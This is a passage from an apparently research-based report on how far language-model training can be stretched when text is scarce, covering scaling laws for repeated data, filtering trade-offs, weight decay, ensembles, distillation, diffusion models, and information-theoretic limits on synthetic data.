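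Enlarging the model eventually stops helping too. In another test with 500 million unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues raised compute to 3 × 10^19 FLOP, where their scaling law predicted that 5 billion parameters and two epochs would be best. Perplexity was 18.16, worse than the 17.73 they had reached with two-thirds of the compute. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with 100 million tokens, for which the law predicts that the best achievable loss starts to rise somewhere between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP. They attribute the problem to training settings that earlier studies held fixed as models grew. When they retuned those settings and averaged the predictions of several models, loss kept falling with more compute. So part of the apparent limit on repeating data comes from how developers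 train their models.

### Three sources of error

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, approach overfitting differently. They add up three sources of error in one quantity, h, which in the symbols used above is:

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ

- **Undercapacity**, a/N^α, is the error of a model too small to represent the patterns in the data. It shrinks as the model grows.
- **Undertraining**, b/D^β, shrinks with every token the model processes, whether new or repeated.
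- **Overfitting**, c × N^γ/U^δ, grows with the size of the model and shrinks as unique data increases.

The loss then follows from h:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, it is about 10.8. When h is small, the law is close to a Chinchilla law plus an overfitting term. When h is very large, the predicted loss levels off at L₀, whereas under the Chinchilla law it grows without limit as data shrinks.

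Bryant and Liu's overfitting term does not include the number of epochs, unlike Lovelace and colleagues' penalty, because the two laws predict different losses. Bryant and Liu record the lowest loss a model reaches at any point in training, assuming that a sensible developer would stop there. Lovelace and colleagues record the loss at the end. If developers stop in time, extra epochs waste compute but do no harm. However, a fixed stock of data still sets a floor on the loss, and that floor rises past a certain model size.

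Bryant and Liu tested the law on nine sets of training runs. Four were their own, covering image recognition, a physics simulation and short children's stories, and five came from published studies of language models. For each set, they fitted the law without the runs that used the most compute, then predicted the results of those runs. They did the same for the runs with the most unique data. Their law beat five older ones in 16 of the 18 tests, and its typical error was about a third smaller than the best rival's. On Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, its error was about 6% for the runs with the most compute and 5% for those with the most unique data, compared with 8% and 7% for the 2023 formula.

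That is good evidence for the law as a general tool, but weaker evidence about repeated text, because only one of the five published language sets includes any repetition. On the stories, which do involve repeated language data, the law's error for the runs that used the most compute was 18%, more than twice that of the effective-data formula. Bryant and Liu did not compare their law with Lovelace and colleagues', but Baron and colleagues did, and found that the four-constant overfitting penalty generally fitted their runs best. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, argue for another form that does not treat the effects of model size and data as separate terms. Researchers agree that repetition eventually hurts performance and that it hurts larger models more on the same text, but they do not agree on a formula.

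### Repeating good text or adding worse text

A developer short of text can repeat the web text that passes a strict filter, or loosen the filter to admit new text of lower quality. RefinedWeb, an openly documented filter that uses rules about language and repetitiveness, keeps about 13% of raw Common Crawl. DCLM-Baseline, a stricter one that also removes duplicates and scores documents for quality, keeps about 2%.

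*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared repeating a smaller dataset with training once on a larger one, at equal compute and with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. Ten epochs on DCLM-Baseline text beat one epoch on a RefinedWeb set ten times as large, provided that weight decay rose with the number of repeats. But the largest model did better with more text of the same quality than with repeats, averaging 0.550 across 22 tasks after one epoch on ten times as much text and 0.523 after ten epochs on the smaller set.

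The choice between repeating strictly filtered text and using more text once matters more in languages with less text than English. *Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026) trained 350-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of German, counting repeats. Repeating 28 billion strictly filtered tokens 3.6 times gave an average benchmark score of 39.2. A single pass over 100 billion lightly filtered tokens gave 36.5, and a single pass over a random sample gave 34.4. The advantage of strict filtering lasted to at least seven epochs. But the filter has to be good. Repeating 21 billion tokens from another group's quality filter 4.8 times gave 33.1, below the random sample.

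Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that with enough compute it is best not to filter the data at all. They took 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of different sizes on each for as long as it helped. Small models did best on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the raw text if trained for long enough. Large models even benefited from extra documents with their words in random order, presumably because such documents still show which words tend to occur together.

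These results are compatible because the experiments measure different things. Fang and colleagues and Aynetdinov and colleagues fix the amount of compute and compare which text produces the best model. Mohri and colleagues test how good a model can get from a fixed stock of text, however much compute that takes. A developer with little compute is better off not using it on low-quality text. But as compute becomes plentiful, another epoch on the good text adds little, while the discarded text still contains something new. Fang and colleagues anticipated this, warning that if data became much scarcer than compute, repeating the larger RefinedWeb set a few times would probably beat repeating DCLM-Baseline many times.

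A developer short of text can also add other kinds of data. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's English training text with Python code and saw no decline in performance on 19 language tasks. They suggest doubling a dataset with code and training for four epochs, which would give eight times as many training tokens with little loss of quality. Their language tests don't show whether the same holds when a developer is short of code.

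Frontier developers are still far from the point at which raw text becomes a better choice than filtered text. Mohri and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach that point rises quickly as the pool of text grows. A model with a billion parameters needed about one epoch on raw text to overtake RefinedWeb when the pool held 670 million tokens, three epochs at 2 billion and ten at 10 billion. Extrapolating to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that dropping the filter would pay off at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training run, and nearly five years away if compute keeps growing fivefold a year. Because the largest pool they tested was 24,000 times smaller than the one in the estimate, the result is a rough guide to the direction of change and can't reliably give a date.

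## Training methods that use more compute to need less data

The laws for repeated text describe ordinary training methods, which developers designed when text was plentiful and compute was not. Other methods might get more out of the same text. To find out how much more, Kim and colleagues asked what the lowest loss is that a fixed body of text allows when compute is unlimited:

L\*(U) = the minimum of L(U, h) over all h

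U is the number of unique tokens, and h is every choice the developer makes, including model size, number of epochs and training settings. The definition doesn't include compute, so a method that uses 1,000 times as much compute to reach a slightly lower loss counts as better.

No experiment can use unlimited compute, so Kim and colleagues had to extrapolate. When a method's loss kept falling as models grew, they trained several sizes and fitted a curve:

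L = L∞ + A/N^α

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches L∞, the curve's *asymptote*. They compare methods' asymptotes because a ranking at one budget may not hold at a larger one. For example, Lovelace and colleagues found that with 250 million unique tokens, strong weight decay made models worse below about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP and better above it.

### Stronger weight decay

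Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. In its simplest form, a parameter θ changes as follows:

θ ← θ − η × (g + λθ)

Here g is the gradient, the direction of change in the parameter that would raise the loss on the current text, η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and λ is the weight decay strength. A parameter can stay large only if the text keeps pushing it the same way. Patterns that recur across many documents provide that repeated push, but the quirks of a single document rarely do, so weight decay makes memorising harder. Researchers call such restraints *regularisation*. λ is usually 0.1, a default that goes back to GPT-3.

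Kim and colleagues worked mainly with 200 million tokens of web text. At the usual weight decay, a 300-million-parameter model overfitted when trained for too many epochs. Enlarging the model didn't help much either. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75.

They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together for each model size. The best weight decay rose from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value. Loss now fell steadily with size, following 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The largest model had seven parameters for every unique token, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio. On this curve, its loss is within 0.04 of the 3.43 asymptote, so making a single model still bigger would gain almost nothing,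 even with strong regularisation.

### Averaging several models

An *ensemble* is a group of separately trained models whose predictions the developer averages. In these experiments, the members were trained on the same text and differed only in their random starting values and the order of that text. With members of 300 million parameters each, the loss fell towards 3.34 as members were added, and the remaining gap was roughly proportional to one over the number of members. An ensemble of three had a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

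The best settings for an ensemble member differed from those for a single model. Training each member for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, so that it overfitted slightly, lowered the asymptote to 3.27. Kim and colleagues then estimated the limit as both the number and size of ensemble members increase.

| Method, on 200 million unique tokens | Loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
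| Ordinary training, best size and epochs | 3.75 | 1× |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Unlimited ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | – |
| The same, with settings tuned for ensembles | 3.27 | – |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models | 3.17 | 5.17× |

A method's data efficiency is how many times as much data ordinary training would need to reach the same loss. Ordinary training here already repeats its text the best number of times, so these gains are in addition to the gain from repetition.

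Averaging helps because some of a model's errors come from chance in its training run, and separate runs produce different errors that partly cancel out. This requires members that are accurate but disagree with one another, which would explain why slightly overfitted members make a better ensemble even though they are worse individually. Kim and colleagues also cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that data often contain several independent clues to the right answer, and a single model tends to learn only some of them. Separately trained models learn different clues, so an ensemble uses more of them.

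Averaging the members of an ensemble removes the variance caused by the training run without requiring new text, which weakens Kasy's claim that only more data can reduce variance. Averaging cannot remove the variance caused by which documents are in the collection, because every member trains on the same ones.

### Distillation and a test on mathematics

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can avoid most of that compute. Kim and colleagues generated text from an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the real and generated text. The ensemble's loss was 3.32 and the new model's was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly. Distillation therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's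 gain. Using a single 300-million-parameter model as the teacher also lowered the loss of an identical student, to about 3.43.

They also tried the approach on an existing model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They continued its training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text, taken from a set of 73 billion, and measured its average score on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Further training | Average score |
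|---|---|
| None | 24.3 |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and several epochs | 35.8 |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 40.6 |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2 |

Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, which is probably too high. The run on 73 billion tokens used the original settings, and smaller batches alone had added almost four points to the run on 4 billion, so a better-tuned run on the full set might well have beaten the ensemble. Almost all of the ensemble's lead also came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It led by less than half a point on the other two benchmarks. Stronger weight decay did not help in this test.

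### Diffusion models

The choice of baseline matters just as much for a rival approach, *diffusion* language models. Ordinary language models are *autoregressive*, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. Diffusion training instead hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. To write, the model starts with only blanks and fills them in over several steps. Because the blanks fall in different places each time, the same passage gives the model a new prediction task in every epoch.

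*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that this helped diffusion models learn much better from scarce text. Repeated text remained almost as good as new for up to 100 epochs, and R\*, the constant for how slowly repeats lose their value, was about 500, compared with 15 for autoregressive models. Ni, Liu and colleagues (*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, 2025) found that diffusion models need two to five times as much data as autoregressive ones in a single pass with the same compute. But they estimated that a 10-billion-parameter diffusion model could train on a trillion tokens for about 1,100 epochs before its loss began to rise.

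The comparisons that favoured diffusion used the usual weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger weight decay, training models of 257 million parameters on 100 million unique tokens.

| Model | Loss, usual weight decay | Loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With strong weight decay, diffusion's advantage disappeared, and the two kinds of model also performed similarly at 140 million and 664 million parameters. This doesn't show that autoregressive models are better, because the loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its true loss, and Xu and colleagues used a weight decay tuned for the autoregressive model in both cases.

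Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar conclusion in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* by testing the method's components separately. They trained models with 600 million parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy over six tasks. An ordinary autoregressive model scored 46.8% and a diffusion model 48.1%. Hiding random tokens in the autoregressive model's input raised its score to 48.0%, so the diffusion model's advantage came mainly from hiding tokens. Stronger weight decay alone raised the autoregressive model's score to 50.0%, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised it to 51.3%.

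Hiding tokens can still add something to strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues call their version *masked-input regularisation*. The model remains autoregressive but trains on two copies of each passage, one intact (x) and one with random tokens hidden (x̃):

Training loss = L(x) + λL(x̃)

In this formula, λ sets how much the second copy counts. The method lowered the loss at every model size tested, by 0.006 at 72 million parameters and by 0.03 at 1.4 billion, and it also worked on computer code. The researchers estimate that it improves the model as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique data would. The second copy roughly doubles the compute for each training step, but the finished model takes no more compute to run.

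### Larger tests and an open contest

The NanoGPT Slowrun is an open contest in which entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text, with as much compute and time as they like, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. The contest is meant to encourage methods that training-speed contests rule out. Q Labs, the research lab that runs it, has also published its own methods for training on scarce data.

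In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed to train an ensemble. They raise and lower the learning rate in two-epoch cycles and save a copy of the model at the end of each cycle, instead of training every member from scratch. Each new copy learns partly from the previous copy's predictions, and a small held-out set determines how much weight each copy gets in the average. With a 1.8-billion-parameter model, this method took 56 epochs in total to match an ensemble of eight separately trained models, which took 256. After 960 epochs the loss was 2.99, which they count as a data efficiency of 12.9×.

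That figure is not comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17×, because the Slowrun baseline is much weaker. Its reference models reach a loss of 4.73 on 100 million tokens. One ordinary pass with the Slowrun model gives a loss of 3.80, which already counts as 2.3×, and four ordinary epochs give 3.37, which counts as 4×. Everything beyond those four epochs therefore adds a factor of about three. It also uses a lot of compute, since the 960 epochs amount to 96 billion tokens of training, about 75 times as many as the reference models need for the same loss.

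A larger test suggests that batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each parameter update, affects how much a model can learn from repeated data. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on pools of 333 million to 3 billion tokens. With a billion unique tokens, the best batch size was 64 sequences of text, while public recipes for models of similar size use 512 to 2,048. For the largest model, cutting the batch size from 512 to 64 lowered the loss from 3.12 to 2.98 and raised the best number of epochs from 8 to 20. Small batches make each update noisier, which probably makes memorising harder. Tuning weight decay also mattered less with small batches. Joining documents in new combinations each epoch and making two changes to how the model stores its vocabulary lowered the loss a little further.

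| Work | Unique tokens | Compared with | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, limit of ensembles | 200 million | Best ordinary training, with repetition | 5.17× |
| Kim and colleagues, best ensemble trained | 200 million | Best ordinary training, with repetition | 3.75× |
| Xu and colleagues, hidden tokens | 200–400 million | Strong weight decay alone | 1.3× |
| Min, small batches | 1 billion | One pass over fresh text, same batch size | 6–8× |
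| Mandal and colleagues, 960 epochs | 100 million | Slowrun reference models | 12.9× |

Because the baselines differ and several of the methods overlap, multiplying these figures together would greatly overstate the total gain.

### Whether the gains would last at frontier scale

The 5.17× estimate depends on extrapolating from curves that were themselves fitted to extrapolated points. Whether those curves keep their shape far beyond the models tested is a bigger concern than random variation between runs, which moved the single-model asymptote by at most 0.02, or about 6% in data efficiency. The 3.75× figure for an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models is safer because it avoids most of this extrapolation.

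Scale is a more serious problem. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens are 180,000 times as many as Kim and colleagues' main dataset and 12,000 times as many as Min's largest pool. Kim and colleagues did find gains of more than 5× at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. Their fitted curves for ordinary training and for ensembles also have nearly the same exponent, α, and nearly the same limit as data grows. If both were exactly equal, data efficiency would be the same for any amount of text:

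Data efficiency = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α)

A₁ and A₂ are the sizes of the data penalty for ordinary training and for ensembles. The number of tokens cancels out of the formula, which is a reason to expect the gain to last as datasets grow, but the evidence covers only an eightfold range of data.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are less optimistic about repetition. They fitted a version of the effective-data formula in which R\* shrinks as the model grows and as each parameter gets more unique text. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, their constants imply that unlimited repetition is worth at most five times the original text for a model with 600 million parameters, but only 1.6 times for one with 70 billion. The 70-billion estimate is an extrapolation to a model more than 100 times the size of their largest. They also used batches of 512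 sequences, which Min found too large for repeated text, and they did not test ensembles.

Ensembling pays off only when compute is very plentiful. Baron and colleagues estimate that training a second model becomes a better use of compute than enlarging the first, or training it for longer, at about:

C ≈ 14,000 × U^1.9

For 100 million unique tokens, the threshold is about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. For the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, it would be about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 300 times the compute of the largest known training run. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that level in three and a half years. The rule comes from experiments with at most 400 million tokens, so extrapolating it to 15 trillion gives only a rough estimate.

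Training with small batches is slow because a model has to finish one update before it can start the next, and smaller batches mean more updates. Min estimated by extrapolation that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens would keep improving for about 214 epochs, which would take 22.6 years on about 6,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In this example, which Min calls illustrative, the main obstacle is time rather than total compute. The run would need about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, less than twice the compute of the largest known training run, but splitting the model across eight times as many chips would still leave about six years of training. Larger batches would be faster but would give up some of the gain from small batches. Separately trained ensembles have an advantage because all their members can train at the same time.

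### How far the data floor falls

Under the Chinchilla law, the data floor is about a seventh of the usual data. A method that makes each token worth several tokens lowers that floor by the same factor. Kim and colleagues' 3.75× gain would lower it to about a twenty-sixth of the usual data, and a 5.17× gain would lower it to about a thirty-sixth. These estimates are rough because the baseline in their comparison repeats its text, whereas the Chinchilla law assumes no repetition. They also assume that the gains would hold at frontier scale.

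With 200 million tokens, ordinary training reached a loss of 3.75, and even unlimited compute would lower it only to an estimated 3.17. The fitted curves suggest that unlimited text would lower it to about 1.9. Unlimited compute would therefore remove only about a third of the avoidable loss, and removing the rest would take more data or a better method.

The gain is also a one-off. At the recent rate of 2.7× a year, growth in training sets would cancel out a fivefold saving in about 20 months. Developers would then need another improvement of similar size, which might come from adding synthetic documents.

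## What synthetic data is and where its information comes from

The last premise of the argument for a limit is that synthetic data adds little that is new. Whether that is true depends on where the data's content comes from, which the word "synthetic" does not specify. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) uses the word only to mean that an automated process, rather than a person, produced the data, not that the data is fake.

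### Four sources

In rephrasing, a model rewrites a real document. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, a Berkeley lecture (Tramel, 2026), gives the example of a sentence reporting that California generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar power. The model rewrites this as a sentence about California's grid, with solar supplying close to 20% of output. The new wording comes from the model, but the state, the year and both quantities come from the document.

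In distillation, the content comes from another model, usually a stronger one. For one set of science questions, Nvidia gave a model a passage about the Diels–Alder reaction, which joins two molecules into a ring, and had it write a question about a particular pair of chemicals. A model then answered the question without seeing the passage, so the chemistry in the answer came from that model's training.

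A verifier lets a developer keep right answers and discard wrong ones. For example, a model can translate a short Python program for computing Fibonacci numbers into C++. The developer can then run both versions and discard the translation if their outputs differ. This test determines which of the model's translations enter the training set.

A simulator generates data from written rules, such as the laws of motion or the rules of a game. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) tests data from grids of cells, in which a small neural network repeatedly updates each cell according to its neighbours. The resulting patterns contain no words and no facts about the world. Language models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters still reached up to 6% lower perplexity and learned up to 1.6 times faster when they trained on these patterns before ordinary text.

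Many methods mix these sources. When a strong model rephrases a document to train a weaker one, it may add facts or explanations that the document lacks, in which case training on the result is partly distillation.

Human text that a model has edited is harder to classify. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, cut web documents into pieces and had a model write a passage of reasoning at each cut to connect the text on either side. This method keeps every human word, but the average document has 1,243 tokens and the average inserted passage has 424, so a document with 32 insertions is more than 90% machine-written. Mathematics training data often combines human and model text too. People write a problem and its final answer, a model writes the working, and the developer keeps any working that reaches the answer. Li, Sun and Deng count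 the working as synthetic even though the problem is real. In such cases, tracing each part to its source is more useful than putting one label on the whole document.

### Four meanings of "replace"

The claim that synthetic data can replace real data can mean at least four things, and the table gives an example of each. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and Phi-4 is a Microsoft language model with 14 billion parameters.

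| Meaning of "replace" | Example | Real data still involved |
|---|---|---|
| No real data anywhere in the chain | AlphaZero | None, only the rules of the game |
| No real data in this model's training set | A model trained entirely on another model's text | Everything the other model learned from |
| Less real data for the same loss | Web documents mixed with rephrased copies | A smaller set of web documents |
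| Better results on one task | Phi-4, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on two sets of science and mathematics questions | About 60% of the training data |

According to Tramel's summary, Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models and found that those trained only on synthetic text did no better than those trained only on web text. However, models trained on a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text learned five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. These results support using less real text, but they refute the claim that a developer loses nothing by leaving it out entirely.

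In the experiment with inserted reasoning, 200 million real tokens with 32 insertions per document lowered the loss as much as an estimated 360 million real tokens without insertions. But Meta's Llama 3.1 generated the insertions, and it had itself been trained on trillions of tokens. The experiment therefore supports replacing only some of the real data for the model being trained. It did not test whether a developer could do without real data at every stage, including training the generator.

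### The argument from the data processing inequality

The most general argument against synthetic data rests on the *data processing inequality*, the theorem that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about its source.

If it rains on half of all days, learning whether it rained yesterday provides one bit of information. A witness who is right 90% of the time provides about 0.53 bits. If a newspaper has no other source, a hundred articles based on the witness's report together still contain at most about 0.53 bits about the rain.

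Applied to a language model, the argument runs as follows:

1. A developer learns about the world, W, only through the data collected, D.
2. The developer computes a model, M, from D and some random numbers that have nothing to do with W.
3. The model generates synthetic data, S, using more random numbers of the same kind.
4. By the inequality, nothing computed in this way can carry more information about W than D does.

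Therefore, training on S, or on D and S together, cannot teach a model more about the world than D already contained.

In symbols, I(W; M) is the *mutual information* between the world and the model, meaning the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality says:

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D)

The proof of the second step is short. There are two ways to add up what D and M together reveal about W:

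I(W; D) + I(W; M | D) = I(W; M) + I(W; D | M)

The vertical bar means "given". I(W; M | D) is the information about W that the model adds for someone who already has the data, and it is zero because the model came from the data alone. I(W; D | M) cannot be negative, so I(W; M) cannot exceed I(W; D).

The theorem is beyond dispute, so one can only object that a premise fails or that the conclusion matters less than it seems to. Distillation avoids the problem for the student model, because D includes everything the generator learned from, and a student trained on much less can learn a great deal from the generator's output. This helps developers who are catching up, but not a frontier developer who has already used all the available data and has no stronger model to learn from.

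### Information from outside

A verifier can break the chain, because the synthetic data then depends on something besides the model. Li, Sun and Deng call such a process *information-open*. If V stands for the verifier's verdicts, the limit becomes:

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D) + I(W; V | D)

The last term is the information about the world that the verdicts add to what was in the data. A yes-or-no verdict can add at most one bit, and it adds less when the outcome is easy to predict. The average is up to one bit per verdict if a model gets half its answers right, but only up to 0.08 bits if it gets 1% right. Random sampling gives the verifier a variety of answers to choose from but adds no information of its own.

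The verifier also has to stay independent of the model. Li, Sun and Deng trained a judge model to assess answers by criteria it inferred itself, then repeatedly retrained it on its own judgements. The judge grew stricter each round until it rejected nearly all the answers, even though the answers hadn't changed. Filtering with a fixed verifier can also do harm. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a simple statistical model and concludes that whether filtering helps or hurts depends on the verifier's bias, its selectivity and the amount of synthetic data used.

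This reply works well for a verifier that measures something in the world, but less well for a proof checker. The axioms and rules of logic fully determine whether a proof is valid. If the training data already contains them, I(W; V | D) is zero, because anyone with unlimited computing power could work out every verdict in advance. Yet checked proofs clearly help models learn mathematics, so the explanation must involve computation as well as outside information.

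### What computation makes usable

Long before language models, philosophers debated a similar puzzle about how anyone can learn anything from mathematics if the conclusion of a valid deduction is already contained in its premises. *The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2009) traces the debate. Carl Hempel accepted that a theorem adds nothing to the axioms and may be new to us only psychologically. Michael Dummett thought this absurd, because it would mean that anyone who accepted a theory's axioms already knew all its theorems. D'Agostino and Floridi argue that deductions can be informative, and they measure how informative a deduction is by the computing resources needed to reach its conclusion.

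The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives an example in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). The largest known prime at the time was 2^43,112,609 − 1, which has about 13 million digits. Arithmetic determines every digit of the first prime after it, and a simple program would eventually find it. But nobody would say that mathematicians knew that prime, because they had no efficient method guaranteed to produce it.

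Language models also contain answers that they cannot easily produce. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, used the fact that models are often better at judging answers than at writing them. They sampled 50 answers to each question and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. This often beat the standard method of choosing the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning the models on the selected answers then improved them without outside feedback. This result contradicts Li, Sun and Deng's claim that synthetic data improves a model only when an outside signal enters the process, if "improves" means giving better answers. Huang and colleagues accept that self-training cannot create information. They describe the gain as computational, because the model's existing knowledge becomes easier to use.

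### Epiplexity

The inequality comes from Shannon's information theory, which cannot measure such a gain because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure of information for observers with limited computing power. Under this measure, computation can increase information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, went further and distinguished between the structure that such an observer can learn and the randomness that it cannot.

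Imagine sending a dataset to a colleague in as few bits as possible. You could first send a program that predicts the data, then send whatever extra bits the colleague needs to correct its predictions. The total length is:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives to the data, and E means the average. A longer program may predict better and need fewer corrections. The program also has to run within a fixed compute budget, T. *Epiplexity* is the length of the program that makes the total shortest, and *time-bounded entropy* is the length of the corrections.

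A page of repeated letters has little entropy or epiplexity, because a tiny program can predict it perfectly. Random digits have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a very short one. Prose and working code have more epiplexity, because longer programs can capture more of their patterns.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a training run. They take the loss on each piece of data when it first appears in training, subtract the finished model's loss on the same piece, and add up the differences. If the difference averages half a bit per token over a billion tokens, the estimate is 500 million bits, or about 60 megabytes. A more rigorous method usually gives estimates several times smaller, but the ranking of datasets is broadly similar.

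Finzi and colleagues first applied the measure to data made entirely by computation. A *cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each on or off, that change according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The researchers trained models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the patterns were so regular that models learned them almost at once. Under rule 30, the results looked random and models made no progress. Under rule 54, models kept improving as they received more compute, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The starting row fully determines the final one, so for an observer with unlimited compute, the final row adds no information under any of these rules. For a real model, only rule 54 produced data with much to learn, although all three rules took the same computation to run.

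The chess example shows that even the order of the data matters. Finzi and colleagues took human games from the website Lichess and wrote each one in two ways, with the moves either before or after the final position. In Shannon's terms, both versions contain the same information. Getting the position from the moves only requires playing them through, but getting the moves from the position requires working out how the game could have reached it.

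The position-first version was harder for models to predict, but with enough compute they learned more structure from it. Finzi and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on two new tasks. The models did equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but the one trained on the position-first version was much better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. It had learned something more useful about chess just because the data was in a different order. Kim and colleagues suggest a similar reason why, in their megadocs experiments, putting a real document after its rephrased versions worked slightly better than putting it before them.

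Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is useful. A model could learn a great deal about cellular automata that never helps with anything else. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this, and the evidence linking epiplexity to performance on new tasks is still thin. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average scores on other tasks, but this comes from small models trained on only five kinds of text. The researchers also rewarded a generator for producing high-epiplexity text, without any outside verifier. Training on its output gave better results on language-understanding tasks than training on the original generator's output. This is more direct evidence that computation alone can make better training data,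 though only at small scale.

The amount left to learn also depends on what the learner already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that generates market crises. A learner that sees only the simulated prices has to discover the patterns behind them. If the learner also has the simulator's code, there may be very little left to discover.

### What no derivation can supply

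A learner with unlimited computing power that knew only the axioms of arithmetic could prove any theorem that follows from them and find the prime that comes after 2^43,112,609 − 1. With the same computing power, a learner that knew only the rules of chess could work out the best move in every position. AlphaZero, starting from those rules, learned to play well enough to beat every human player. But neither learner could work out whether it rained in Lisbon yesterday, because the axioms and the rules are the same whether it rained or not. They contain no information about the weather, and by the data processing inequality, neither does anything derived from them.

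A learner that knew the laws of physics could simulate weather, but to simulate yesterday's weather it would also need to know the state of the atmosphere on some earlier day, which only measurement can provide. The measurements would have to be extremely precise, because small errors in a chaotic system grow quickly. Finzi and colleagues point out that an observer who cannot predict the exact state of a chaotic system may still learn how often it visits each kind of state. Without such measurements, a good simulator could therefore teach a model what December in Lisbon is usually like, but not what the weather was there yesterday.

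The same applies to any fact that depends on observation, such as who won an election or how patients responded to a new drug. If someone has recorded the fact, synthetic data can repeat it in many forms, which may make it easier to learn. Synthetic data can also combine records. If one document gives a scientist's date of birth and another gives the date of their discovery, a model can work out how old the scientist was at the time. But if nobody recorded the fact and no existing record implies it, generated text can include it only by a lucky guess, which the model couldn't tell from a wrong one.

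Synthetic data therefore adds little about observations nobody has recorded, but it can add much that is new by working out the consequences of what is already known. More compute can keep producing such consequences, and a proof checker can help sort the true ones from the false. New observations have to come from a process that interacts with the world, such as a laboratory that tests the molecules a model proposes, or people who report whether the model's advice worked.

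## Synthetic text in pre-training and how much real text it saves

Most synthetic text for pre-training comes from a model rewriting documents that the developer already has, so it contains no new observations. A second model then trains on the originals and the rewrites together. If it learns more this way than from repeated passes over the originals, the developer needs less real text to reach the same loss.

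### A rephrasing pipeline

At first, developers made synthetic pre-training text mostly by asking a large model to write textbooks or stories from its own knowledge, which required the most capable and expensive models. In 2024, Maini, Seto and colleagues instead had a smaller model rewrite existing web pages, so the model only had to restate facts already on the page. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) reports that their method, Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training (WRAP), made pre-training more than three times as fast. DatologyAI sells data curation, and Maini was one of the two core researchers on its project.

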